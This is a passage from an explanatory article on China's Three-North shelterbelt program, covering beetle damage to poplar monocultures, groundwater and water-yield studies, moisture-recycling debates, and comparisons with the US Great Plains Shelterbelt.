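In other parts of the program, insects killed the poplars first. The Asian longhorned beetle, which is native to China and Korea, lays eggs under the bark, and its larvae tunnel into the wood and cut off the flow of water and nutrients. Poplars four to ten years old die after two to four years of continuous attack, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Global review of forest pests and diseases*.

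The beetles can fly more than a kilometre but usually go only 50 to 75 metres to find a new host, and in Beijing's poplar groves infestations spread by less than 300 metres a year. In a continuous belt of poplar, however, the next host is only a few metres away. People also moved larvae between provinces in wooden crates and pallets.

Luo and colleagues write that the beetles devastated most of the planted poplar and willow in parts of the Three-North region, mainly because large areas had been planted with a single susceptible species, variety or even clone. The review *Microbial Control of Invasive Forest Pests with Entomopathogenic Fungi* reports that more than 90 million infested trees were destroyed in Ningxia and Inner Mongolia between 1980 and 1990. The Japanese aid agency JICA (1999), which spent five years helping Ningxia study the beetles, reported that forest insects were killing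 40,000 cubic metres of standing timber there each year.

National totals are much less certain. The International Reporting Project's *Bugs’ Infestation is Much Worse Than in Chicago* (1999) cites a Chinese study that put the damage at $100 million, while *Density-Dependent Growth and Fitness in Dastarcus helophoroides* cites losses of about $1.5 billion a year in the Three-North poplars alone. Some counts combine trees killed by beetles with trees people felled to stop them. EPPO's *Anoplophora glabripennis(ANOLGL)*, in a European plant-health database, cites a figure of 0.6 million hectares infested by three longhorned beetle species in 2002, which would be about 9 percent of China's poplar plantations. That was a serious but limited loss for the country as a whole, though a county in Ningxia could lose nearly every tree.

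### How a shared weakness becomes a regional loss

Clones share weaknesses, and trees of the same age grow old together. Anything that can kill one tree in such a plantation, such as a beetle, a dry decade or a fire, can kill most of the others. Hou fears fire most at Saihanba, a celebrated larch plantation in Hebei, where one spark could burn more than 66,000 hectares.

A hypothetical example shows what mixing species can change. Suppose each species has a 20 percent chance of dying out in a county within forty years. One agency plants 1,000 hectares with a single species. Another plants 250 hectares with each of four species, whose fates are independent.

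| | One species | Four independent species |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 200 hectares | 200 hectares |
| Chance of losing everything | 20% | 0.16% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 20% | 18% |
| Chance of losing nothing | 80% | 41% |

The expected loss is 20 percent of the land whether the agency plants one species or four. With four, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about one in 600. That matters for a shelterbelt because a county that loses all its trees has no protection until new ones grow. But the agency with four species has a 59 percent chance of losing at least one of them, so an official who gets blamed for any dead stand may prefer to plant only one.

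Real species are never fully independent, since a drought affects all of them. If n species cover equal areas, each with a chance p of being lost, the standard deviation of the share lost (a measure of how far it tends to stray from the average) is

√( p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n )

where ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two species. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always die together. With p at 20 percent, the standard deviation is 40 percentage points for one species and 20 for four independent ones, but 32 for four species with a correlation of 0.5. Four kinds of poplar that root at the same depth and attract the same beetle are hardly better than one.

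The example also assumes that all four species are equally hardy. If poplar has a 20 percent chance of dying out and the other three each have a 30 percent chance, the mixture will lose 275 hectares on average, compared with 200 for poplar alone. But the chance of losing everything will still be much lower, at about one in 185 instead of one in five.

### Do mixed stands do better?

The best-developed tree mixtures are designed to control beetles. In Ningxia, Luo and colleagues proposed stands of 45 to 50 percent species that the beetles do not infest, 45 to 50 percent resistant poplars, and 5 to 10 percent bait trees such as maples. The bait trees draw beetles away from the poplars, and foresters treat the bait trees with insecticide to kill the beetles that gather there.

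*Decision-making and integrated benefit evaluation of resistance to Anoplophora glabripennis disaster* compared six layouts for field shelterbelts in the irrigated part of Ningxia. A mixture of 65 percent main species, 25 percent non-host trees and 10 percent bait trees scored highest, at 0.948, and a pure stand of the main species scored lowest, at 0.369. The score combines pest resistance with economic, ecological and social benefits, so it depends partly on how the evaluators weighted them and is not a direct measure of tree survival.

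Mixed planting may also help by attracting the beetle's enemies. *A review of non-microbial biological control strategies against the Asian longhorned beetle* (Johnson, Coyle and colleagues, 2024) describes Chinese projects that encouraged woodpeckers by planting mixed forest, keeping dead wood and providing nests. In one county in Gansu, woodpeckers helped to cut larvae from 16 to 3 per tree in three years. But that was in a poplar forest, so woodpeckers can do much to control the beetle without mixed planting.

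The evidence that mixing species helps with drought is weaker. Hou says that poplar mixed with sea-buckthorn, a native shrub, makes forests that are moister, hold more soil and have fewer pests. The shrub spreads from its roots and is so hard to remove that officials organized campaigns to get rid of it in the 1980s. Hou's claim about mixed forests is plausible, but Hou promoted sea-buckthorn to senior officials and gives no measurements in the interview. Sea-buckthorn also uses water, so a mixed stand planted too densely could dry the soil as badly as a pure one.

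A badly chosen companion tree can help the pest. Luo and colleagues list Russian olive among the trees that the beetle does not infest. *光肩星天牛成虫阶段取食不同树种对寿命和繁殖的影响* ("Effects of adult feeding on different tree species on the lifespan and reproduction of the Asian longhorned beetle"; Sun Zuoxiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which adult beetles ate the leaves and twigs of five kinds of tree and all had the same willow logs to lay eggs in. Those fed on Russian olive lived longest, began laying soonest and laid the most eggs. The experiment doesn't show what would happen in a real shelterbelt, but a tree that is useless to larvae can evidently be good food for adults.

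Careful design did not guarantee healthy stands either. JICA's project used its findings on site conditions and stand structure to lay out model forests, but beetles were attacking one of them the year after planting.

Mixing also takes more work, because an agency has to raise several species, match each to its site and stop the faster-growing ones from shading out the rest. Under Gansu's rules, planters should move away from single species and combine deep-rooted with shallow-rooted trees, but the rules still recommend one species for narrow belts and alternating rows of different species only for wide ones. The rules give no reason for the exception, though a belt of two or three rows leaves little room for trees that grow at different speeds.

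When Zhangbei began replacing its dead trees, it planted poplar cuttings again, at least in part. Beijing Review (2013) reported that 95 percent of the new trees had survived by early September and that some of the cuttings had reached an average height of one metre, but the poplars of 1976 had also grown well at first.

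## How did planners misjudge the water that trees would use?

A poplar sapling uses only a small part of the water the grown tree will need. Officials who counted the living trees in a plantation after three or five years therefore could not tell whether the land had enough water to keep those trees alive for forty. They would have learned more from a simple water budget showing where the rain goes.

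### The water balance

Rain that falls on a piece of land returns to the air, runs off or stays in the ground:

P = E + R + ΔS

P is precipitation, E is evapotranspiration (water that returns to the air from soil and through plants), R is runoff, and ΔS is the change in water stored in soil and aquifers. Water yield is P − E, the water left for rivers, soil and aquifers. If plants use more water than the rain brings, yield is negative and the difference comes out of storage.

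A hypothetical site gets 450 millimetres of rain a year. Grass uses 410 millimetres, and the other 40 feed streams and springs. A plantation on the same land uses 470 millimetres, which is possible only if its roots reach stored water. The streams dry up, and the aquifer loses 20 millimetres a year.

The water table falls by much more than 20 millimetres, because groundwater fills only the gaps between grains of sand or rock. The share of an aquifer's volume that drains out as the water table drops is its specific yield. If that is 0.1, the yearly fall is

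0.02 m ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 m

or 6 metres in 30 years. Wells that reached water when the trees went in could be dry before the trees are old.

The trees in this example use only 15 percent more water than the grass. Water yield is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can make a deficit look like a surplus. A planner who underestimated the plantation's water use by 5 percent, at about 447 millimetres, would have predicted that the aquifer was safe. At real sites, some rain runs off in heavy storms whatever grows there, which increases the deficit, and groundwater may flow in from neighbouring land, which reduces it.

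In *Salix psammophila afforestations can cause a decline of the water table* (2021), Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how planting a willow shrub affects groundwater on the Ordos plateau in northern China. They used two pairs of lysimeters, which are containers of soil fitted with instruments. One pair was 1.2 metres deep and the other 4.2 metres, and each pair had one container of bare soil and one planted with a willow. At least 6 millimetres of rain had to fall before any water soaked in. They concluded that in the plateau's present climate, large-scale planting of the shrub reduces or stops groundwater recharge (the rain that sinks below the roots and refills the aquifer). Bare soil is a fair comparison for moving dunes, but it would exaggerate the effect of planting willows on grassland.

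### Why young trees hide the problem

The plantation in the example would take years to reach its full use of 470 millimetres. Suppose its use rises evenly from the grass's 410 millimetres over fifteen years. For the first ten years it uses no more than the rain supplies. The streams shrink, but the water table doesn't drop, and the trees are healthy at every survival check. The deficit begins in the eleventh year and reaches its full size in the fifteenth. After 30 years the water table has dropped by 3.5 metres and is still falling by 0.2 metres a year.

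Water already in the soil can delay the trouble further. Rain from wet years collects below the shallow roots of grass, where trees can reach it. If the deep soil held 300 millimetres of usable water, a deficit of 20 millimetres a year would take fifteen years to use it up. After that, trees that cannot reach groundwater have to live on each year's rain, and a drought can kill them. The first German spruces similarly lived off old soil. In Zhangbei, the poplars that later died grew as well for ten years as those that survived, which fits this pattern.

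Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Forestation Aggravates Water Supply Decline* (2026), estimated how new forest and climate change affected China's water yield between 1980 and 2020. One of their two models was a formula for average evapotranspiration:

E = P × (1 + w × PET/P) / (1 + w × PET/P + P/PET)

PET is potential evapotranspiration, the water that would evaporate if the supply never ran out, and w describes how effectively the vegetation draws on soil water. The value of w is set at 0.5 for land without forest, 1.0 for partly recovered forest and 2.0 for fully developed forest. For a hot site with 450 millimetres of rain and a PET of 1,640 millimetres, the formula gives evapotranspiration of 410 millimetres for grass, 425 for partly recovered forest and 436 for fully developed forest. Water yield, the rain that remains after evapotranspiration, therefore falls from 40 millimetres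 to 25 and then to 14.

Sun and colleagues modelled how forest planted or regrown between 1980 and 2015 affected water yield in 168 large river basins. Yield fell by an average of 12 millimetres a year when they treated this forest as partly recovered, and by about 27 when they treated it as mature. The lower estimate agreed better with a more detailed monthly model. Both estimates cover the same period and neither is a forecast, but the gap between them suggests that the loss of water could more than double if the forests mature.

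The formula assumes that storage doesn't change over the long run, so evapotranspiration can never exceed rainfall, and no value of w would give the 470 millimetres of the earlier example. In dry country, a planner who relied on it could predict that rivers would shrink, but not that trees would empty an aquifer. Sun and colleagues also left out land with less than 300 millimetres of precipitation, which includes much of the Three-North region, on the grounds that it cannot support healthy forest.

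### How much vegetation can the Loess Plateau support?

Vegetation carrying capacity is the most plant cover or growth that a site's water can sustain. Researchers have estimated it most often for the Loess Plateau, 640,000 square kilometres of easily eroded soil in the Yellow River basin. Since 1999 the government's Grain for Green program has turned farmland there into forest and grassland.

Feng, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Revegetation in China's Loess Plateau is approaching sustainable water resource limits*, estimated that plants on the plateau could add 400 grams of carbon per square metre a year, give or take 5, before their water use left residents short. Growth was already close to that limit. The margin of error applies only to conditions at the time. In a drier climate with heavy human water use, the limit could fall by 36 percent, to about 256 grams, and in the best case it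 could rise by 43 percent, to about 572.

Ecosystem optimality theory holds that natural vegetation settles at the share of ground cover best suited to its climate. In *Excessive afforestation and soil drying on China's Loess Plateau*, Zhang and Yang (2017) used this theory to estimate that the best plant cover for the plateau was 43 percent on average. Satellite data showed 48 percent in the decade up to 2010. They concluded that overplanting was the main reason the soil was drying out, especially in the middle and east of the plateau.

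*65% cover is the sustainable vegetation threshold on the Loess Plateau* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets a range of 53 to 65 percent without calculating a water balance. The lower figure comes from historical estimates of plant cover between about 2070 and 221 BCE, before farming and war stripped most of it. The upper figure comes from models that predict where plant species could live in the climates of the 2030s, 2050s and 2070s. These models are fitted to the places where each species grows now, so if some of today's trees are living on stored water, the models will count those places as suitable.

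| Estimate | What it limits | Limit | Observed | Reserves water for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Plant growth | 400 g of carbon per m² a year | Close to the limit | Yes |
| Zhang and Yang | Plant cover | 43% | 48% | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Plant cover | 53–65% | About 65% | No |

The two limits on cover conflict. A county with 50 percent cover would be overplanted by Zhang and Yang's limit but could add more plants by Chen and colleagues'. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since Chen and colleagues scaled satellite greenness between the growing season's lowest and highest values, and a different scale would give a different percentage. The two teams also asked different questions. Zhang and Yang asked what cover suits the climate, while Chen and colleagues asked what has grown there before and might grow there later. Feng and colleagues asked how much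 could grow without leaving people short of water, which is the most useful question for a planner. Their answer depends on how much water people take, so it can't serve as a fixed cap.

All three estimates put the plateau close to or beyond its limit. That is some reason for caution, though the third adds little support because its upper end reflects what grows there now.

*Resilience of the large-scale ecological restoration* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared vegetation with its water supply across the whole Three-North region from 2001 to 2022. The region became greener overall, but resilience, the ability to recover from a setback such as a drought, declined in 48.2 percent of the vegetation, particularly in forests. Planners who looked only at greenness would have missed this decline. More productive vegetation was more resilient within the water limit but less resilient beyond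 it.

Forests were most resilient where they used all of the precipitation, which left nothing for rivers or wells. A limit that protects the forest can therefore still leave people without water.

The forecasts from this work look much less reliable than the trend it reports since 2001, because the forecasts changed between versions while the share of vegetation losing resilience stayed the same. At a conference in April 2025, Xu and colleagues forecast that 6.5 percent of the region would face a risk of degradation by 2050 and another 22.2 percent a possible risk. The published version, summarized in Beijing Forestry University's *China's giant green wall threatened by thirst, BFU study warns* (2025), gives 1.8 and 11.1 percent under an intermediate scenario for greenhouse gas emissions.

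### Measuring groundwater from orbit

Few wells in northern China have long public records, so researchers estimate groundwater from gravity. The GRACE satellites fly in pairs, one behind the other, and the distance between them changes slightly as they pass over places with more or less mass. Month-to-month changes over land come mostly from water. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Forest Stand Structure in Groundwater Storage Decline*, used these data for the Three-North region and subtracted the water that a computer model placed in soil, snow and leaves:

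groundwater = total water − soil moisture − snow − water on leaves

Each term is a change from the average for 2004 to 2009. The remainder can include more than groundwater, because the model's soil is only 2 metres deep. If tree roots dry out the soil below that depth, the calculation counts that as lost groundwater.

The study found that groundwater storage fell by an average of 5.47 millimetres a year between 2003 and 2023. With a specific yield of 0.1, that would lower the water table by about 5 centimetres a year. Storage fell by 9.16 millimetres a year where forest had expanded and by 6.95 where it had shrunk. Trees could explain the difference of about 2 millimetres a year, but something else must have been draining both kinds of land.

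Luo, Wang and colleagues also compared types of forest in places where vegetation depends on groundwater. Storage fell by 1.06 millimetres a month under mature stands of a single conifer species, 0.67 under mature pure broadleaf stands and 0.31 under mature mixtures of conifers. They recommend planting more mixed forest, although they also found that storage fell by 1.25 millimetres a month under young mixtures of conifers and broadleaf trees, faster than under the mature pure conifers.

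The comparison is weak evidence against planted monocultures. GRACE can only distinguish areas a few hundred kilometres across, so a pure stand and a mixed stand in the same valley get nearly the same reading. The results for each type of forest therefore depend heavily on where it grows. Spruce had the fastest losses, 3 to 4 millimetres a month, and it grows mainly in the Tianshan and Qilian mountains. The Tianshan also had the fastest losses in the region, but its glaciers are shrinking, and GRACE detects that as lost mass too. The spruce stands with those losses were 100 to 200 years old, so they predate the program, which began in 1978. Poplar, which planners did choose, was linked to slower losses than the conifers.

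Two anonymous referees raised objections in the open review of *Role of Forest Stand Structure in Groundwater Storage Decline*. One asked for major revisions because the data are observational and do not separate the effect of forest type from the effects of climate, terrain, irrigation and geology. The same referee noted that the forest survey dates from 2014 to 2018, while the groundwater trend covers two decades. The other noted that forest type, age and species seem to be missing from the model used to rank the causes of the decline, and asked why one graph appeared to show the satellite estimates and the well measurements moving in opposite directions. The fall in storage is still credible, because 16 of the 21 wells used as a check agreed with the satellites on its direction, but the link to particular kinds of forest is not well established.

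### Trees, irrigation and climate

Luo, Wang and colleagues ranked the causes using a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates direct and indirect effects. Temperature had the largest effect, at −57.6 percent. Greenness had the largest effect among the human factors, at −20.5 percent, and the team calls vegetation restoration the leading human cause of the decline. By contrast, *Assessing the ecological effects of the World's Largest Forestry Eco-engineering* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used satellite images and more than 50,000 field plots to assess the program's first 45 years, and attributed only 7.8 percent of the region's decline in water storage to the program.

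The two percentages measure different things. Zheng and colleagues give a share of the decline. Luo, Wang and colleagues converted all their variables to a common scale, so their −20.5 percent means that when greenness is one unit higher on that scale, groundwater is lower by about a fifth of its usual variation. It does not mean that plants caused a fifth of the decline.

Greenness also includes natural regrowth and irrigated crops, not only planted trees. Luo, Wang and colleagues included irrigation in their model, but they used the irrigated area, estimated from provincial statistics, rather than the volume of water pumped. If farmers pumped more water onto the same fields, the crops could become greener while the irrigated area stayed the same, and the model could attribute the effect of the pumping to the vegetation.

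Other studies suggest that pumping explains much of the fall in groundwater. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden costs of a thriving Yellow River*, found that groundwater in the Yellow River basin fell by 7.7 millimetres a year from 2003 to 2020. In a hydrological model, irrigation contributed 6.6 millimetres a year, or about 86 percent. If the effects add up, trees, coal mines and everything else account for little more than 1 millimetre a year. They may not add up, because evapotranspiration was also 3 millimetres a year higher in heavily replanted areas, and both trees and irrigated crops release water into the air.

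*Unintended Groundwater Depletion in Inner Mongolia Driven by Grazing Ban-Induced Irrigation Expansion* (Li, Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares Inner Mongolia, a region of China, with the neighbouring country of Mongolia. Rainfall increased in both between 2003 and 2024, but total water storage fell by 2.11 cubic kilometres a year in Inner Mongolia and by only 0.25 in Mongolia. Cropland had expanded by 56,400 square kilometres in Inner Mongolia and 12,500 in Mongolia, while the areas of restored grassland were much closer, at 27,300 and 19,200. Simulations without human water use showed storage rising with the rain, so the paper attributes the decline to irrigation. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of irrigation, because Inner Mongolia also has many coal mines and shelterbelts.

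Their title points to a use of water that planners could easily miss. Bans on grazing were meant to restore the grass, but they encouraged irrigated farming, presumably because animals kept off the pasture still needed feed. A restoration policy can therefore drain an aquifer even if the restored plants use no more water than before, and calculating how much water trees use would not reveal this.

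Changes in climate also matter, particularly for rivers. Sun and colleagues attributed 77 percent of the fall in water yield in their 168 basins to climate and 23 percent to forest, using the setting for partly recovered forest. With the setting for mature forest, forest accounted for 28 of the 67 millimetres lost, or about 42 percent. (They give 21 percent, which doesn't match their own figures in millimetres.) They also reviewed 91 field studies covering 112 watersheds. River flow had declined in 85 of these, and forest was the main cause in more than half of those 85, including every one smaller than 1,000 square kilometres.

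The small watersheds help to explain how 8 percent of a regional decline could still be a serious local problem. If Zheng and colleagues' 7.8 percent applies to the groundwater decline of 5.47 millimetres a year, planting would account for 0.43 millimetres a year, averaged over the whole region. But forest cover rose only from 5.05 to 9.69 percent, so the new forest occupies less than a twentieth of the land. If the loss occurred entirely beneath it, groundwater storage there would fall by about 9 millimetres a year. At a specific yield of 0.1, the water table would drop nearly 3 metres in 30 years. This is a rough estimate that combines two studies and assumes that the program created all the new forest, but it shows that wells beside a plantation could dry up even if planting caused only a small share of the regional decline.

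The program's share of the decline is also small partly because much of the planting failed. Only 40.1 percent of the area planted since 1978 became established, according to Zheng and colleagues, and dead trees use no water. If planters kept more trees alive without changing where they planted them, that share would grow.

To settle the disagreement, researchers most need metered records of pumping, along with measurements from wells beneath plantations and nearby grassland on the same aquifer, far from irrigated fields. Until those data exist, the best reading is that irrigation lowers groundwater more than planted trees do in the farmed parts of northern China, while trees can be the main cause of decline in small, unirrigated catchments. Ending tree planting without reducing pumping would not save the region's aquifers.

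### Does the water come back as rain?

The Soviet foresters who hoped that trees would moisten the air of the south were partly right, because some of the water that trees release falls again as rain. This process is called moisture recycling. Planners who ignore it will overestimate how much water a country loses by planting trees, at least if the country is as large as China.

*Land Cover Changes Redistribute China's Water Resources Through Atmospheric Moisture Recycling* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how changes in land cover, including new forest and restored grassland, affected China's water from 2001 to 2020. It used a model that follows water vapour from where it evaporates to where it falls as rain. The changes raised evapotranspiration by 1.71 millimetres a year and precipitation by 1.24. About 73 percent of the extra vapour came back as rain within China, and water yield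 fell by 0.46 millimetres a year. The losses were largest in the arid northwest, at 1.14 millimetres, because much of its moisture blew to the Tibetan Plateau, which gained 0.38.

Makarieva, Nefiodov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Methodology for Assessing Vegetation Impacts on the Atmospheric Branch*, object that the method could not have found anything but a loss. It takes the winds as given and treats vapour as a passive passenger. If new plants add an amount ΔE to evapotranspiration, the rain that comes from this added vapour, ΔP, cannot be larger, so

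ΔP ≤ ΔE

and the change in water yield is

ΔY = ΔP − ΔE ≤ 0

Water yield can rise only if the winds change, so that moist air enters the region faster or leaves it more slowly. Makarieva and colleagues think forests cause such a change through a "biotic pump", in which evapotranspiration increases the inflow of moist air, bringing more rain than the trees use.

The inequality is correct, and it determines the sign of the result for China as a whole, but not the size, which could have been anywhere between zero and a loss of 1.71 millimetres. Nor does it determine the sign for every part of the country, since a region can receive rain from vapour that plants elsewhere released, as the Tibetan Plateau did. An and colleagues therefore learned something about which regions gain water and which lose it, provided that the winds stay much the same. They did not show that new vegetation reduced China's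 water yield, because they ruled out by assumption the one process that could have raised it.

Makarieva and colleagues also point to the trends in reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a model.

| Yearly change in millimetres | Evapotranspiration | Precipitation | Water yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of land cover, China | +1.71 | +1.24 | −0.46 |
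| ERA5 reanalysis, China | −0.86 | +0.35 | +1.21 |
| MERRA-2 reanalysis, Loess Plateau, rainy season | +1.3 | +3.1 | +1.8 |

Water yield rose in both reanalyses, but Live Science's *China has planted so many trees it's changed the entire country's water* reported the estimated loss as a reduction in the fresh water available to people and ecosystems, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a measured decline. The overall rise does not prove that vegetation increased the yield. If yield rose by 1.21 millimetres and the new vegetation lowered it by 0.46, it would have risen by 1.67 without the vegetation. Makarieva accepts in *China at an Ecohydrological Crossroads, Part III* that an opposite observed trend does not by itself make such an estimate wrong.

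The evapotranspiration figures are harder to reconcile, since it is odd for a greening country to release less water. ERA5 calculates evapotranspiration with a model of the land surface rather than measuring it, so the decline may not be real. This also makes ERA5 weaker evidence against An and colleagues.

A better test is a climate model in which the winds can respond to the plants. *Impact of revegetation of the Loess Plateau of China* (Ge, Pitman and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 growing seasons, once with the plateau's 2001 vegetation and once with its 2015 vegetation. The later vegetation released more water into the air and left less in the soil and rivers, but rainfall did not change. This counts against a strong biotic pump on the plateau but doesn't rule one out, because the weather at the edges of the simulated region came from a reanalysis, so the plants could not draw in more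 moist air from beyond those edges. In other simulations rainfall increased, in one case by enough to make up for the extra evapotranspiration over northern China.

Global models avoid the problem of edges. *Land water availability altered by historical land use and land cover change* (2025) used several of them and found that water yield tended to fall where people had cleared forest. This fits Makarieva and colleagues' view better than An and colleagues' result. But the worldwide effect was too small to be statistically significant, and Makarieva and colleagues warn that models differ even on whether more vegetation raises or lowers water yield.

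Makarieva and colleagues propose that rivers shrink because recovery has two stages. At first the air is dry and extra vapour adds little rain, so water yield falls. Once the air is moist enough, rain increases faster than evapotranspiration and yield recovers. If so, a project that stopped in the dry stage would lose water without getting the later gain. But under this theory rivers fall in the early decades whether or not the forest will eventually succeed, so planners can't tell from falling rivers whether a project is working. Makarieva and colleagues do not say how moist the air must become or how long this would take in a place like Inner Mongolia.

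Even if the hypothesis is right about the second stage, the trees have to survive the first. It also applies to vegetation developing into a mature, varied forest, and Makarieva and colleagues recommend many species with different rooting depths and shade tolerance. A belt of poplar clones that dies after 40 years would never become such a forest. Rain that falls on the Tibetan Plateau also does nothing to refill the wells of a county in the arid northwest, where An and colleagues found the largest losses.

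## Was central planning the cause of the failures?

Central planning alone does not explain the dead trees, although officials far from the land set the planting targets, chose poplar and misjudged the water. The American government also planned the Great Plains Shelterbelt centrally, and most of its trees lived. China's Three-North program lost more than half of what it planted but still protected some soil and crops.

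### The Great Plains Shelterbelt

Roosevelt wanted continuous strips of trees, a mile apart, in a 100-mile-wide zone from Canada to Texas. He hoped they would change the climate of the plains and shelter the whole eastern half of the country. The Forest Service kept the width but gave up the continuous strips, according to *Protecting the Breadbasket with Trees?* (Li 2021). Its foresters put the zone's western edge roughly where rainfall became too low for seedlings, allowing for differences in evaporation between north and south. They judged that 56 percent of the zone had good soil for shelterbelts and 5 percent was entirely unfit, and they planned to adapt the planting to each place. They also knew that trees could fail there. The service's own plan, *Possibilities of Shelterbelt Planting in the Plains Region*, mentions surveys in 1934 and 1935 that found nothing left of many older plantings.

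The service first wanted to own the land, but financial and legal difficulties prevented this, so it signed agreements with individual farmers instead. Officials still set quotas and decided where in each county the belts should go, but they had to negotiate for each strip. A farmer gave up the land, prepared the soil and promised to preserve the belt, and got trees, fences and rodent control in return. If the value of the land is included, the project paid about half the cost. Nobody irrigated the trees. The foresters mostly planted nursery seedlings instead of seed, and used more than 30 species of trees and shrubs, most of them native (Grosset-Touba, Papp and Taylor 2024, *Rain follows the forest*).

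By 1942 the project had planted 30,233 belts for nearly $20 million, or about nine cents a tree. Li reports that 73 percent of the trees survived and that less than 5 percent, presumably of whole belts, had disappeared by 1954. In 16 counties of Kansas, Nebraska and Oklahoma, about 9 percent of the belts had disappeared by 1974. The foresters were also lucky that the drought was ending in the project's last years, when they planted most of the trees.

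Li used the boundaries of the zone to estimate how the belts affected farming. Simply comparing counties with and without belts could have made the belts look harmful, because the farmers who had suffered most from the dust may have been the keenest to sign up. For 234 counties, Li used the share of each county inside the zone to predict how much of it the belts protected, then used this predicted protection to explain changes in farming between 1910 and 1992. The method works if the boundary affected farming only through the trees, which is plausible because the zone's exact width came from Roosevelt's liking for a 100-mile belt.

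For every additional tenth of a county under protection, farmers turned 1.3 to 3.1 percent of their land from crops to pasture, and revenue from animal products rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. A simplified version of Li's model shows why. If θ is the share of a farm under crops, its profit is

C(θ) + L(1 − θ)

where C is the profit from crops and L the profit from livestock. The farmer does best when one more hectare would earn the same under either use:

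C′(θ) = L′(1 − θ)

Trees shade and shelter cattle and do them little harm. They also shelter crops, but they compete with them for water and light and occupy land that could grow more crops. If trees raise the return on pasture by more than the return on cropland, the farmer will convert cropland to pasture until the two returns are equal again.

Crop production fell in the west of the zone because the belts got in the way of irrigation equipment introduced in the 1950s. In the east, where farmers needed irrigation less, crop revenue rose in later decades. The trees brought real benefits, but the planners, who meant to save the country's breadbasket, had not foreseen that cattle farming would gain the most.

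Grosset-Touba and colleagues looked for effects beyond the belts. They estimated which counties lay downwind by tracing where summer winds would carry imaginary particles from the planted counties within 24 hours. Then they compared how weather and farming changed after 1942 in more and less exposed counties. Summer rain rose by 2.5 percent, or 2.1 millimetres a month, in counties at the 75th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 25th, and the average daily high fell by 0.28°C. Crop failures became less common, and corn production rose by 50 percent, mainly because farmers switched to corn from crops such as wheat.

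The increase in corn is large for an extra 2 millimetres of rain a month. Midwestern farmers were switching to hybrid corn in the same decades, and if they switched faster downwind of the belts, the estimated effect of the trees would include some of the effect of the hybrids. Controls for location, soil erosion and irrigation make this less likely but don't rule it out. Li compared the zone with neighbouring counties, some of them downwind, so if the trees did bring those counties more rain, Li's comparison would understate how much the trees helped crops.

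### What the Three-North program achieved

Zheng and colleagues' estimate that forest cover rose from 5.05 to 9.69 percent between 1978 and 2022 is cautious. *Growing Under the Green Great Wall* (Gao, Xu and Zhao, 2025) gives 13.6 percent for 2017. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions, because the program's boundaries and forest categories changed over the years and Zheng and colleagues kept to those of 1978. Shrubland grew by 184 percent, but forest of full-sized trees grew by only 42.5 percent.

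Zheng and colleagues put planting success at 40.1 percent of 471,113 square kilometres, or about 189,000 square kilometres. The total net gain in forest is almost exactly the same (4.64 percent of 4.07 million square kilometres), which suggests that they credited the program with all the new forest. The true success rate would be lower if some of that forest grew back unaided, and higher if people cleared older forest in the same years.

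Fields behind well-established shelterbelts yielded 4.3 to 9.5 percent more. Since the belts effectively protect only 10.2 percent of the farmland, the gain for the region as a whole is much smaller:

0.102 × 4.3% ≈ 0.4%

0.102 × 9.5% ≈ 1.0%

The trees also take up land. If belts occupy a share *a* of a field, they add to its harvest only when they raise the yield on the rest by more than

a / (1 − a)

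A belt on 5 percent of a field has to raise yields by about 5.3 percent to break even, which is near the low end of the measured range. AIRCAS's *Earth Observation Reveals Spatial Patterns of Farmland Shelterbelts in Three-North Region* (2026) maps the whole network by satellite and reports 915,000 kilometres of belts on 1.58 million hectares in 2022, or 2.83 percent of the farmland. If all that land could have grown crops, the belts would have reduced the region's total grain harvest. This test is too harsh, because some belts probably stand on roadsides and canal banks, and one year's harvest doesn't reflect the value of holding the soil in place. But it does show how much the program loses by leaving gaps. The network's connectivity score was only 0.34, with clear gaps in farming areas such as the Hetao Plain and the Hexi Corridor.

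The benefits for soil look larger. The area suffering from water erosion shrank by 447,363 square kilometres, and Zheng and colleagues attribute 61 percent of this reduction, or about 273,000 square kilometres, to the program. A news summary from the Institute of Applied Ecology instead reports a 61 percent fall in the eroded area, which is a different claim. The program also stored 1.96 billion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to 5 percent of China's industrial carbon dioxide emissions over the same period. It did less to hold back the desert, its best-known purpose. Zheng and colleagues credit it with only 15 percent of the reduction in desertification, which they blame on the low success of the planting and a large loss of grassland.

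Gao and colleagues, whose working paper comes from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), looked for effects on farming in 355 villages across China. They reasoned that if the program prevents sandstorms, the villages with the most sandstorms in 2000 should have gained the most as the forest grew. In outline, their model was

y = β × S × F + controls + village effect + year effect

where y is an outcome such as farm productivity, S is the number of sandstorm days in the village in 2000, and F is the program's total forest area in a given year. The village effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about a place, and the year effect absorbs whatever affected all villages at once. The controls include local forest, income and weather.

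For each unit of S × F (one sandstorm day times 1,000 square kilometres of forest), sandstorms fell by 1.43 percent. Productivity (output relative to all inputs) rose by 1.33 percent for grain and 3.4 percent for cash crops such as cotton. Wheat and maize needed less labour per hectare, but rice and soybeans needed more, perhaps because the trees left less water for crops that need a lot of it.

The direction of these results is believable, but the size is not. In the paper's example, 1,000 square kilometres of new forest raises grain productivity by almost 16 percent in a village that had 11 sandstorm days in 2000. The program has gained about 4,300 square kilometres of forest a year on average, which would nearly double the village's productivity every year.

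The design also has trouble separating the forest's effect from other changes over the same years. As the forest grew, S × F rose in every village that had sandstorms, and fastest in the sandiest ones, so anything else that helped sandy villages in that period would look like an effect of the forest. One candidate is the weakening of surface winds in East Asia, which Gao and colleagues mention. They also tested milder dust, expecting no effect, but that estimate is highly significant too. When they moved the base year from 2000 to 2013, 2014 or 2015, the results switched between positive and negative. They take this as support for their method, but it could equally mean the method is fragile.

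### Farmers and tree stumps in Niger

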